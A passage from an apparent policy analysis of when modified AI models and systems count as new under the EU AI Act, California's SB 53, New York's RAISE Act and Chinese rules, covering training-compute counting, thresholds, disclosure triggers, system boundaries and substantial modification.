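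The wording could matter for models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025, whose providers have until August 2027 to comply. Clifford Chance thinks that if a third party significantly changed one of these models after 2 August 2025, the modified version would not inherit this grace period, and the rules should apply to the third party straight away. That seems right, since the grace period is meant to help providers with models they had already released. But the lawyers had to infer it, because "provider of the modified model" could mean either the provider of a new model or a new provider of an old one.

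The European Commission predicted in 2025 that few modifications would, for the time being, reach the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. Composer 2 appears to be one that does. If the figure from Cursor's vice-president is right, the modification took about three times as much compute as the original model, or about nine times the threshold.

### What goes into the total

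In an annex to the guidelines, the European Commission explains how to count training compute. The general rule is to include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission thinks a complete list is impossible because techniques change too quickly, so it gives examples.

| Compute spent on | In the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Calculations that directly contribute to adjusting the weights | Yes |
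| Generating training data that the public cannot access | Yes, including data the developer discards |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Exploratory research that only teaches people something | No |
| Training the teacher for a distillation | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | No |
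| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The compute used to generate discarded data counts because the developer needed that data to find the data it kept. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. It gives no reason for excluding the compute used to train the teacher model.

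The two rules on inherited abilities count all the training compute behind abilities acquired through another model's weights, but almost none of it when they are acquired through that model's outputs. Suppose the unrelated model N took 5×10²⁴ FLOP. If a developer averages its weights with those of a compatible model that took 9×10²⁴, the total is 1.4×10²⁵, which passes the EU threshold. If the developer instead trains the second model on N's answers, the total includes the compute used to generate any answers that aren't public, but none of N's 5×10²⁴. The rule is clear enough on this point. The complaint is about its design, because the developer might obtain similar skills either way.

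Merging also makes the compute count ambiguous. Take two variants of M, each with 10²³ FLOP of further training, and average them. If M's pre-training counts once, the total is 9.2×10²⁴ FLOP. If it counts for each variant, the total is 1.82×10²⁵. Counting it once is more sensible, since the developer performed those calculations only once, but the annex contains no instruction on this.

Self-distillation, which Cursor used for Composer 2.5, raises a similar problem because the teacher and the student are the same model. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a teacher even where the teacher "coincides with the concerned model". Read literally, this would let a developer leave out the model's own pre-training, but the annex also requires developers to count everything that directly contributed to the weights. The second requirement surely has to take precedence, or any developer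 could reduce its compute total with a short round of self-distillation.

The Commission also defines "training compute" in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". It uses a broader cumulative count for models with systemic risk and for deciding whether a model is one of them. M-code might therefore have one figure for the one-third test and a higher one for the 10²⁵ threshold. It is unclear whether the compute used to generate a model's answers during reinforcement learning contributes "directly" to parameter updates. For a model trained heavily with reinforcement learning, such as Composer 2, including this compute or leaving it out could considerably change the fraction used in the one-third test.

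### A reported total of 8×10²⁴

Even with a settled list, developers have to estimate the compute. The European Commission lets them use any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. One method is to multiply the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed used. For one reference model, the Commission took 370,000 chip-hours from the developer's documentation and assumed that the chips ran at 50% of peak speed, which gave 6.5×10²³ FLOP. If the real share had been 40%, the true figure would be a fifth lower.

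Suppose a provider honestly reports 8×10²⁴ FLOP. If that figure can be off by 30%, the true total may lie anywhere between 5.6×10²⁴, which is well under the 10²⁵ threshold, and 1.04×10²⁵, which is over it. The same doubt affects every report from about 7.7×10²⁴ to 1.43×10²⁵, because 10²⁵ is within 30% of the reported number.

An error in estimating compute is a measurement error, which a better definition of "model" would not fix. Once it is agreed what to count, the provider either passed 10²⁵ or did not. The statute's presumption depends on the compute actually used, not the estimate, and the guidelines do not explain what happens to a provider whose estimate was acceptable but fell on the wrong side of the threshold. The Commission could fill this gap by requiring notification whenever the upper end of the estimated range passes 10²⁵. This would catch every model above the threshold whose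 provider had estimated properly, but in practice it would lower the threshold for reported figures to about 7.7×10²⁴ and include some models that never reached 10²⁵.

### A modifier who takes M over the threshold

A second firm trains M with another 2.9×10²⁴ FLOP and sells the result under its own name. The added compute is 32% of M's original 9×10²⁴ FLOP, just under a third. The annex counts the compute behind the weights that a developer starts from, so the modified model's total is 1.19×10²⁵ FLOP. This is over the threshold, so the model's "provider" has to notify the Commission.

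It is hard to say who has to notify. M's developer kept M below 10²⁵ FLOP, and another firm's changes are not part of M's lifecycle. The second firm did not reach the one-third mark, so it is not a provider under the indicative criterion. On a mechanical reading, nobody has to notify, even though M's developer would have had to if it had done the same training itself.

The European Commission explicitly addresses modifications of models that already pose systemic risk, but not modifications that take a model into that class. When a smaller change is made to a model already in the class, the original provider has a continuing duty to assess systemic risk. M's developer has no such duty, because M was below the threshold. This gap is narrow, because a single modification using less than a third of the original compute can take a model past 10²⁵ FLOP only if the original took more than 7.5×10²⁴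 (four thirds of 7.5×10²⁴ is 10²⁵), as M did.

The second firm could still be the provider under the vague test behind the criterion, because a change that makes the law presume high-impact capabilities could well count as a significant change in "systemic risk". This is probably the best answer, since the second firm chose to do the training and controls the resulting weights. It also fits the Act's definition of a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market under their own name. But an official who took this view would have to justify departing from the number in the guidelines.

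Measurement error makes the case harder still. If each estimate could be off by 30%, M's compute could be anywhere from 6.3×10²⁴ to 1.17×10²⁵ and the modification anywhere from 2.03×10²⁴ to 3.77×10²⁴, so the true fraction could be anywhere from 17% to 60%. If M's developer had published no figure and the second firm could not estimate one, the substitute threshold of 3.3×10²² would apply. The modification would exceed it many times over, so the second firm would know that it had a provider's duties without knowing that its model had passed 10²⁵.

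The Commission could close the gap by making whoever takes a model past 10²⁵ FLOP its provider, whatever fraction of the training compute they contributed. This rule would be unambiguous, but a hobbyist who briefly fine-tuned a model just below the threshold might acquire duties meant for the largest AI companies.

### Three modifiers in a row

In the last example, three firms modify M in turn, each starting from the previous firm's version. Each adds just under a third of the compute used to produce the version it received, so the amounts below are very slightly too high.

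| Modifier | Compute added | Total afterwards | Addition as a share of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0×10²⁴ | 1.20×10²⁵ | 33% |
| Second | 4.0×10²⁴ | 1.60×10²⁵ | 44% |
| Third | 5.3×10²⁴ | 2.13×10²⁵ | 59% |

Each modification multiplies the total training compute by nearly 4/3. Three modifications multiply it by nearly 64/27, or 2.37, and eight would increase it almost tenfold. If "original model" means the version that a modifier starts from, none of the three firms exceeds the one-third threshold. More than half of the final compute would then come from firms that would not count as providers under that criterion.

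If "original model" means M, the first firm stays just below the threshold, but the second and third exceed it. One could also add up all the modifications since M, including those by other firms. This would be a harsh test, because a fourth firm would exceed the threshold even if it added almost nothing. The guidelines refer to "the modification" and "the original model" in the singular and seem to be written for a single firm making a single modification.

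This ambiguity has the same structure as the problem with small updates and moving baselines. The Commission could define the baseline as the most recent version whose provider had duties under the Act. The first firm would then compare its work with M and have no duties. The second would also compare its work with M, reach 44% and become a provider. The third would start again from the second firm's version and stay just below the threshold. Small modifications by firms in between would still go uncounted, so the Commission would also have to decide whether to add them.

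A similar question arises when a single company makes many small updates. Suppose a company that isn't yet a provider updates M every week, each time using 1% of M's training compute. After 34 weeks it has used more than a third of M's compute in total, though each update used far less. If M's own provider had made these updates, the lifecycle rule would count them together, so it would be consistent to treat the company's updates as one modification too. The guidelines leave this to interpretation.

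### Objections to counting compute

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but prefers it because it combines model size with the amount of training data and providers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission has left open the use of benchmarks in future. Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal to treat a modified model as new if its behaviour has changed enough, measured either directly or by a proxy. This would track significant changes in capabilities, which the Commission says it cares about, more closely than a count of operations does. However, someone would again have to choose tests and margins, and a modifier could find out only after training whether it had become a provider.

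Critics also point out that these rules ignore computation during use. A developer can often get better answers from an unchanged model by letting it work longer on a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none imposes a duty based on this compute. M-agent adds nothing to M-chat's total, however much its tools and longer working time improve its performance. The paper concludes that training thresholds are useful for screening models early but cannot govern what happens afterwards. Defining "same model" more precisely would not close this gap in coverage.

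A more basic worry is that regulators rely on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical way to check that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its training runs. The 30% margin allows for honest mistakes, so it does not protect against a developer that leaves out a run. The paper also notes that the EU's threshold stays fixed while the compute used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months. At that rate, the compute used for a frontier model grows from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about twenty months. The Commission can adjust the threshold through secondary legislation. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider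 whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them, and whether outsiders could verify this.

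## When a new version counts as a new model for registration and disclosure

A developer whose model is above a compute threshold also needs to know which later releases need a new report or register entry. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required a report whenever a frontier developer deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so versions that stay inside the company need no report.

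The developer must publish this transparency report on its website by the time of deployment. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, such as the risk that the model helps someone make a biological weapon. A system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's tests and safeguards, can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

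### What "substantially modified" means in California

The California Legislature defined twelve terms for the Act, including "property" and "model weight", but not "new", "version" or "substantially modified". The Act requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how the developer "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Taken alone, this requirement is circular, because disclosures are due when a model is substantially modified, and the developer has to explain when a model is modified enough for disclosures to be due.

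It is unclear whether the developer's own test is final. The word "determines" suggests that it might be, and a court could then ask only whether the developer had followed its framework. But frontier developers below the revenue limit must also report on substantially modified versions, and they don't need a framework, so "substantially modified" must have some meaning independent of one. Also, if the developer's test were final, a company could write one that no update would ever meet. A court is therefore more likely to treat the framework as the developer's interpretation of the law, and to overrule that interpretation if it is unreasonable.

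The bill's drafts suggest what "substantially modified" means but do not define it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the version of 8 July 2025, which would have required developers to explain when a model had been modified enough for them "to conduct additional assessments and publish a transparency report". This tied the phrase to whether the earlier risk assessment was still adequate, whereas the final text refers only to disclosures. The July version would also have let a developer reuse an earlier answer if its reasoning had "not materially changed", making reports on minor updates easier to produce. The enacted text has no such provision.

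Under SB 1047, a predecessor bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced a new covered model. Anything fine-tuned below that level would have been a "covered model derivative", the bill's term as recorded by LegiPlex.

#### What a court could use

The most obvious source of a definition is an older California statute, Assembly Bill 2013 of 2024. It requires developers to publish documentation on training data for each generative AI system and each "substantial modification" of one, a requirement mentioned in the legislature's summary of SB 53. The statute defines the term as a new version, release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance", including through retraining or fine-tuning. M-chat would clearly qualify. But "materially" is about as vague as "substantially",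 and a developer could argue that legislators who knew of this definition chose not to copy it.

SB 53 counts the compute used for "material modifications" and requires reports on "substantially modified" versions. Courts often presume that a legislature uses different words to mean different things, so some material changes may not be substantial. But that presumption doesn't help determine how much larger a substantial change has to be.

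The Act also requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, and the legislature stresses in its findings that the public needs "timely and accurate information". One could infer that a version is substantially modified if the last report would mislead its readers. This test works well when an update makes a model much better at designing viruses, but not when the developer adds Welsh to the supported languages. The old list is then wrong, but hardly anyone would call the model substantially modified. A court could limit the test to errors that matter for catastrophic risk, but it would then have to decide how much they matter.

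The Act does define an "artificial intelligence model", as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to produce outputs. But the definition leaves unclear whether the software around the weights is part of the model. If it is, a developer that removes a safety filter has modified the model. If the model is only the trained network, which fits better with the Act's references to training, the developer has changed nothing that requires a report. The broader interpretation would serve the Act's purpose better. It would also make Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 two versions instead of one, because their safeguards differ.

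#### Baselines and penalties

As with the 100 programming problems, small updates can add up to a large change if a developer compares each release only with the previous one. The Act does not rule out this comparison, because it refers to "an existing frontier model" without specifying which. The sensible baseline is the version described in the last transparency report, because readers rely on that report. The legislature could have set this baseline by adding a few words.

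Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and only large frontier developers face one. A smaller frontier developer that publishes nothing breaks the Act but can't be fined under it. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which analyzes the September draft, notes that lawmakers had cut this maximum from $10 million to address opposition. If a large developer ships five updates without a report, it could owe up to $5 million or nothing, depending on how many of them officials count as substantially modified.

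A developer might respond by loosening its own test. It would have to publish the new framework within 30 days and justify the change, but only if the change was a "material modification" of the framework. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define that phrase either.

### Triggers in other rules and proposals

New York's RAISE Act has the same trigger. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* shows that the framework must likewise explain when models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The main difference is that New York could define the phrase by rule. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reports that an office in the state's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the Act. California's Department of Technology can only recommend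 changes to certain definitions, and this phrase is not among them.

The New York law does not cover companies that only use, host or license another company's model, or build applications on it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that these activities do not make a company a frontier developer. So if a company other than M-chat's developer builds M-agent, it owes no report, however much the tools add to what M-chat can do.

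The EU instead requires a provider to give notification when its model meets the compute condition or when the provider learns that it will. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, the same provider does not have to notify again when it improves the model. This is simpler than deciding whether each update is substantial, but the list of notified models would not show how often a model had changed.

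The EU also plans a public database of high-risk AI systems. Under the AI Act, most providers must register a system intended for one of the listed sensitive uses before placing it on the market or putting it into service. Each entry needs the system's trade name and "any additional unambiguous reference" that allows people to identify and trace it. The provider chooses the name and must keep the entry up to date. Whether a changed system needs a new entry or only a corrected one probably depends on whether the change is a "substantial modification", a separate term in the Act.

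In China, providers register services. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), providers must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities if they offer the public a service "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which govern the filing procedure, give providers ten working days to report changes to the filed information. A provider that replaces its model's weights may only have to amend its filing. The quoted criterion is also vague, since almost any popular chatbot could influence public opinion.

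Anthropic has proposed several triggers for new or updated system cards under a future American federal law. In 2025, it wanted developers to update a system card "if the model is substantially revised". By the end of that year, in a post on SB 53, it had changed this to "if models are substantially modified". Anthropic (2026) now proposes a system card whenever a developer releases a covered model or adds "a major new capability". This is somewhat narrower, because a model that loses some of its refusals has arguably gained no capability. The change might therefore not require a new card, even if it made the model more dangerous.

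The 2026 proposal partly makes up for this by also requiring a risk report at least every six months. Such a deadline does not require deciding whether a model is new, and it would catch a long series of small updates. But a serious change could go unreported for almost six months, so the deadline works better as a supplement to a release-based trigger than as a replacement.

### How developers draw the line

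OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to meet both Californian and European requirements. The document never uses the phrase "substantially modified". In the closest passage, OpenAI promises to update its report on a model subject to the EU AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples include a material change in capabilities through further training and a new use that materially increases risk.

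It is debatable whether this answers California's question. OpenAI could say that the same reports serve both laws, since the framework equates them with California's transparency reports. But the company's passage on updates covers only models under the EU Act, so a reader in California would have to guess whether the same test applies under California law.

The framework uses a good baseline for measuring change. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and it asks whether capabilities have materially changed "since the last update" of the report. Small changes can therefore add up to a reason for a new one. But OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, so two equally large modifications could be treated differently because of its release schedule.

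Releases from before and after SB 53 took effect show how uneven the practice has been:

| Release | Document at launch | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | None; a model card followed in April | The release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025 | None | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | None; a model card followed in August | xAI said it had run internal evaluations |
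| OpenAI's GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Update to the GPT-5 system card | Safety measures were largely the same |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Its own system card | None needed |

In the Gemini case, critics told Fortune (2025) that Google had broken public commitments to governments. Google's answer depended on what counts as a release, because it had promoted the model as its most capable yet and let people use it, but still regarded it as experimental. SB 53 leaves less room for this argument because its definition of "deploy" doesn't exempt experimental products. A Fortune (2025) article on Grok 4 describes system cards as an industry standard that xAI appeared to have skipped. Both companies marketed their releases as new models, so vagueness about modified versions cannot explain the missing documents.

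The OpenAI releases are closer to the borderline. The company treated GPT-5.2 as an addition to the GPT-5 family but gave GPT-5.3-Codex a separate card, although the version number rose by a tenth each time. Whether a developer publishes an update or a new card may matter little to readers if both contain the same test results. SB 53 is consistent with this, since it specifies what information the developer must publish but not in what form.

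GPT-5.3-Codex also led to a public complaint under SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said a statement in its safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous wording in the framework. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The reported dispute was about a safety commitment, not whether the model was new, but a developer's test for "substantially modified" could lead to a similar dispute. The company writes the test, interprets it when a release is due, and can face a penalty if the Attorney General interprets it differently.

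Documents can also change without a new model. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) recorded 251 modified sentences in a July 2026 revision of the card. Many of the changes were to spacing, punctuation and page numbers, and the revision also added a changelog. Anyone who counted each revised system card as a new model would have wrongly counted this one.

### How many entries the M family needs

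M's 9×10²⁴ FLOP is below the thresholds in the American laws, so this comparison uses twenty times as much compute for the whole family. M then takes 1.8×10²⁶ FLOP, M-chat adds 5% to that, and M-mini takes 2% as much as M, or 3.6×10²⁴. One large developer makes and releases all four models in the order shown. It offers M and M-4bit as downloads and M-chat and M-mini as public chatbots.

| Rule | M | M-chat | M-4bit | M-mini | Entries or reports |
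|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York reports | Yes | Almost certainly | Unclear | No | 2 or 3 |
| EU notification | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| EU high-risk database | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Chinese filing | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Probably | 1 or 2 |
| Register of weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Register of pre-training runs | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |

The last two rows are options for a national registry of large models, such as the one Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed in 2023. The EU database has no entry for any of the four because none is a system for a listed high-risk use. If a hospital supplier built a triage system on M-chat, that system would need an entry.

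M-chat is an easy case in California. M only continues text, while M-chat follows instructions, so its intended uses and risks are different. M-4bit is hard because the developer has to test it before deciding whether it is "substantially modified". If the copy refuses dangerous requests as often as M-chat did, the existing report still describes it well. If it refuses somewhat less often, as Kaya found with one small model on one test, someone has to decide whether the drop is substantial. Whether a report is required also depends on who made the copy. An outsider who quantises M-chat with a single command has not trained a frontier model and so does not have to produce a report, even if the resulting file is identical to the developer's.

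Under the EU rules, M-mini does not automatically require a new notification, whether or not it counts as the same model as M. If it is part of M's lifecycle, the developer has already notified the Commission, and if it is a separate model, it falls below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

In California, M-mini is exempt because of a late change to the bill. The July draft required large developers to report on every new foundation model, including small ones. By September, lawmakers had excluded models below the compute threshold. Some developers publish documentation for small models anyway. According to ConductAtlas (2026), Google's list of its latest model cards in August 2026 had separate entries for several models in the lighter Flash and Flash-Lite lines.

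## AI systems, substantial modification and the validity of certificates

Under the AI Act, a hospital triage tool built on M-chat is a high-risk system, and its supplier must put the whole tool through a conformity assessment, not just the network inside it. This duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Whoever applies this rule must know what belongs to the system, because a change to something outside the system does not modify it.

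### Where a system begins and ends

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quote the Act's definition of an AI system. The definition covers any "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The system may be more or less autonomous and may adapt after release. These conditions separate AI from ordinary software, but they don't help determine where one system ends and another begins, because the definition uses the word "system" without defining it. A server running two chatbots meets the conditions as a whole, and so does each chatbot on it.

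According to Sun and colleagues, a system contains one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration connecting these and "any additional components". For agents, these additions include memory stores, planning modules and mechanisms for using tools. M-agent therefore contains M-chat's weights, the prompt that explains the tools and the program that carries out the model's commands.

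Data is harder to classify. Sun and colleagues say that a database built into the product can be a component, whereas the text a user types is an input and stays outside the system. A web page that M-agent fetches resembles both. It is like an input because M-agent's maker doesn't control it. But the maker designed the agent to fetch pages, and their contents shape its answers just as a built-in database would. The phrase "any additional components" provides no test for such cases. Sun and colleagues are also not quite consistent about the system prompt. In their text, a stored prompt can be a core component of the system, but their table classes it as an input and not a component.

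A company can have a reason to define its AI system narrowly. Sun and colleagues describe the dispute over Clearview AI, an American company whose face-recognition system was trained on up to three billion images. When regulators accused it of violating privacy, the company replied that its algorithm was a neutral tool, separate from the database of numerical face descriptions it searched. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law, so the claim that the algorithm was separate from the database probably did not decide the outcome.

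### The problem of the many

Philosophers call a general form of this difficulty the problem of the many. Peter Unger introduced it in a 1980 paper of that name, using the example of a cloud. A cloud thins out gradually, so many droplets near its edge are neither clearly part of it nor clearly outside it. Two collections of droplets that differ only by one such droplet are equally good candidates for being the cloud. There seem to be either a vast number of clouds in that part of the sky or none. P. T. Geach made the same point with Tibbles, a cat who has a thousand hairs and is alone on a mat. Tibbles minus any one hair seems to be as good a cat as Tibbles, so there seem to be 1,001 cats on the mat.

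The problem differs from a sorites because it needs no series of small steps. All the candidates exist at the same time, and all are good ones.

M-agent clearly includes the weights, the prompt and the program that runs them. Suppose it is unclear whether it also includes five other things: the browser, the search engine it queries, the customer's document store, a safety filter run by M-chat's developer, and the operating system that executes its commands. Each can be included or excluded, so there are 2⁵ = 32 candidates for the system. All of them meet the Act's definition, because they infer outputs from inputs and influence an environment, but no official would ask the maker to register 32 systems.

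David Lewis's "Many, But Almost One" (1993) offers two solutions. The candidates for Tibbles overlap almost completely, so for everyday purposes we can count them as one. This works less well when the doubtful part is large. Lewis's example is a house with an attached garage. The house with the garage and the house without it differ considerably, but the owner still has only one house. For such cases Lewis used supervaluationism. Each admissible way of making "house" precise picks out exactly one candidate, so "there is one house" is true on all of them, even though nothing settles which candidate is the house.

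M-agent is more like the house than the cat, because the part in doubt, the search engine, is large. The supervaluationist solution gives the maker one system and one register entry, but it doesn't settle whether that system has changed. If the search engine's operator alters its rankings, M-agent changes on the sharpenings that include the search engine and stays the same on the others, so "M-agent has been modified" is neither true nor false.

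A written list of components would fix this, and the AI Act almost requires one. The technical documentation for a high-risk system must describe how the system interacts with hardware and software that are not part of it, so the provider has to state where the system ends. Sun and colleagues support a similar proposal for models, in which the provider would declare the boundary in its documentation in advance. However, a provider may leave out the components most likely to change or cause trouble.

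### Several systems treated as one

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, several AI systems that form part of a more complex one would together count as a single system when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that supply data to a decision-making system. Arthur Cox explains that the rule is meant to prevent circumvention.

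The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Without the combination rule, a company could split a recruitment tool into separate modules for extracting facts from CVs, comparing those facts with the job description and sorting the results, then claim that several of the modules were exempt. The rule also covers agents that work through "linked actions" towards a high-risk purpose, as quoted in *European Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Classification*. If M-agent collected applicants' work histories and passed them to a separate ranking program, the two would count as one system.

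The software industry association BSA opposes this in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), objecting that the developer of a harmless component would acquire high-risk duties because of what another company did with it. The Act itself makes whoever gives a system a high-risk purpose its provider. BSA's objection is about who is responsible, so the Commission could meet it by naming one company responsible for the combined system, without changing the system's boundary.

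BSA also complains that "material influence" lacks a reliable boundary and that a test of whether components are "genuinely separable" is unworkable. "Material influence" certainly has borderline cases. A module that drops career breaks from CVs influences the ranking and one that changes the font does not, but it is unclear whether a module that shortens long CVs to a page does. BSA would rather rely on each system's intended purpose, but people can disagree about purposes too.

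The draft is not binding, and the European Commission took comments on it until 23 July 2026. In September, BSA was still arguing for changes to the final version. The combination rule applies only when deciding whether a system is high-risk. It does not require officials to use the same boundary when deciding whether the system has been modified.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system, made after the system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

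CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written by the information-systems professor Daniel Schnurr, examines these conditions in detail. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series, which is relevant to the paper's recommendation that providers be spared frequent reassessment.

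#### After release

The first condition is nearly sharp, because a system is first supplied on a particular date. Testing on live products makes it somewhat less sharp. Providers often give a new version to a random share of users to compare it with the old one. CERRE points out that one could describe this as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research before release but not testing in real-world conditions, for which high-risk systems have a separate procedure. If 5% of users receive the new version in March and everyone else in April, a provider and an official might disagree by a month about when the change took place.

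#### Not foreseen or planned

The second condition depends on what the provider wrote in the assessment documents. If the documents describe particular changes, anyone with access can check whether a later change is among them. But because the provider writes them, it partly controls which changes will count as substantial. CERRE calls this a "strategic choice". A provider that describes many future changes at the start will need fewer new assessments later.

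How far this can go depends on what "foreseen" means. A vendor might write that it will "replace the underlying language model from time to time". Every later replacement would then be foreseen in the ordinary sense, even though nobody had examined any of the new models.

Article 43(4), which requires the new assessment after a substantial modification, has a stricter test for systems that "continue to learn" after release. Changes to such a system are exempt if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory text, adds that the provider must have assessed them. CERRE concludes that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

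This exemption doesn't clearly cover systems whose weights stay fixed between releases. A provider of such a system could rely on the looser words "foreseen or planned" in the definition and argue that predicting a change is enough. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would put fewer limits on an engineer who replaces a whole model than on a system that adjusts itself slightly every day. The phrase "continue to learn" is also vague. The recital describes systems that adapt automatically, and it is unclear whether this includes Ferrario's hospital system, which the provider retrained every night for about a month.

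A provider that writes a broad plan must show that the system would meet the requirements throughout the planned range. How much this deters providers from planning broadly depends on who checks. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Where a notified body (an outside assessor) has certified the system's documentation, the provider must tell that body about any planned change that could affect compliance or purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or just a supplement to the certificate. The wording is just as vague in that case, but the notified body, rather than the provider, is the first to apply it.

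#### Affecting compliance

"Affected" can mean at least three things. The sensible reading is that a change affects compliance when it makes the earlier finding of compliance unreliable. Recital 128 supports this, since it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. If any influence counted, almost every retraining would be a substantial modification, including one that makes the system more accurate. If only an actual breach counted, the provider would have to establish that the system fails the requirements before learning that it must be assessed, which would defeat the purpose of the assessment.

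Choosing that reading removes the ambiguity but leaves vagueness of degree. The requirements include an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and there is no exact point at which a fall in accuracy makes an old finding unreliable. A system can also improve on one scale and get worse on another. Suppose that retraining raises a recruitment tool's overall accuracy from 85% to 86% but lowers it for applicants over fifty from 84% to 79%. The tool may have become unfair to older applicants despite the overall improvement.

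#### Changing the purpose

The other route to a substantial modification, a change of intended purpose, is vague for a different reason. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. As with Ferrario's techno-functions, whether the purpose has changed depends largely on how detailed the description is. Using a tool to rank applicants for management jobs is a new purpose if the documents give the purpose as "ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs", but not if they give it as "ranking job applicants".

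A regulator can use numbers to reduce the vagueness about compliance, for instance by ruling that accuracy may not fall by more than two points for any age group. Numbers help little with the vagueness about purposes, for which the regulator needs a list of uses that count as separate. The Act's list of high-risk uses partly meets this need. CERRE suggests that moving a system from one listed use to another is a substantial modification, but finds an expansion within a single listed use harder to judge.

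#### Small updates

The definition only partly fixes a baseline. The initial assessment is the baseline for what the provider foresaw, but the definition refers to "a change", in the singular, and its results, so a provider could judge each small update separately.

CERRE proposes a periodic check on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to providers' burdens. Certificates from a notified body already provide a crude version of this check, because they expire after at most four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products. Providers that assess their own systems have no such expiry date.

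#### The missing guidelines

The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, CERRE still described them as forthcoming. The draft guidelines on classification do not cover the subject. According to a footnote in that draft, the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when other companies take over a provider's duties.

Providers may need to know what counts as a "substantial modification" before they plan any changes. The European Commission notes that the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their designs undergo "significant changes" after it. Under the Act's recitals, this phrase is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". Whether the high-risk rules apply to an older system at all therefore depends on the same vague concept.

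### A recruitment tool and four variants

CERRE applies the definition to a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applications. The vendor had the tool assessed for ranking candidates against the skills needed in entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the assessment did not anticipate it. The paper adds four milder variants but does not decide whether they are substantial modifications. The answers given for them here are based on the wording of the definition.

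| Change | Condition in doubt | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion decisions, new data and video analysis | None | Substantial |
| Use for every job the retailer advertises | Purpose, and perhaps compliance | Depends on the vendor's wording |
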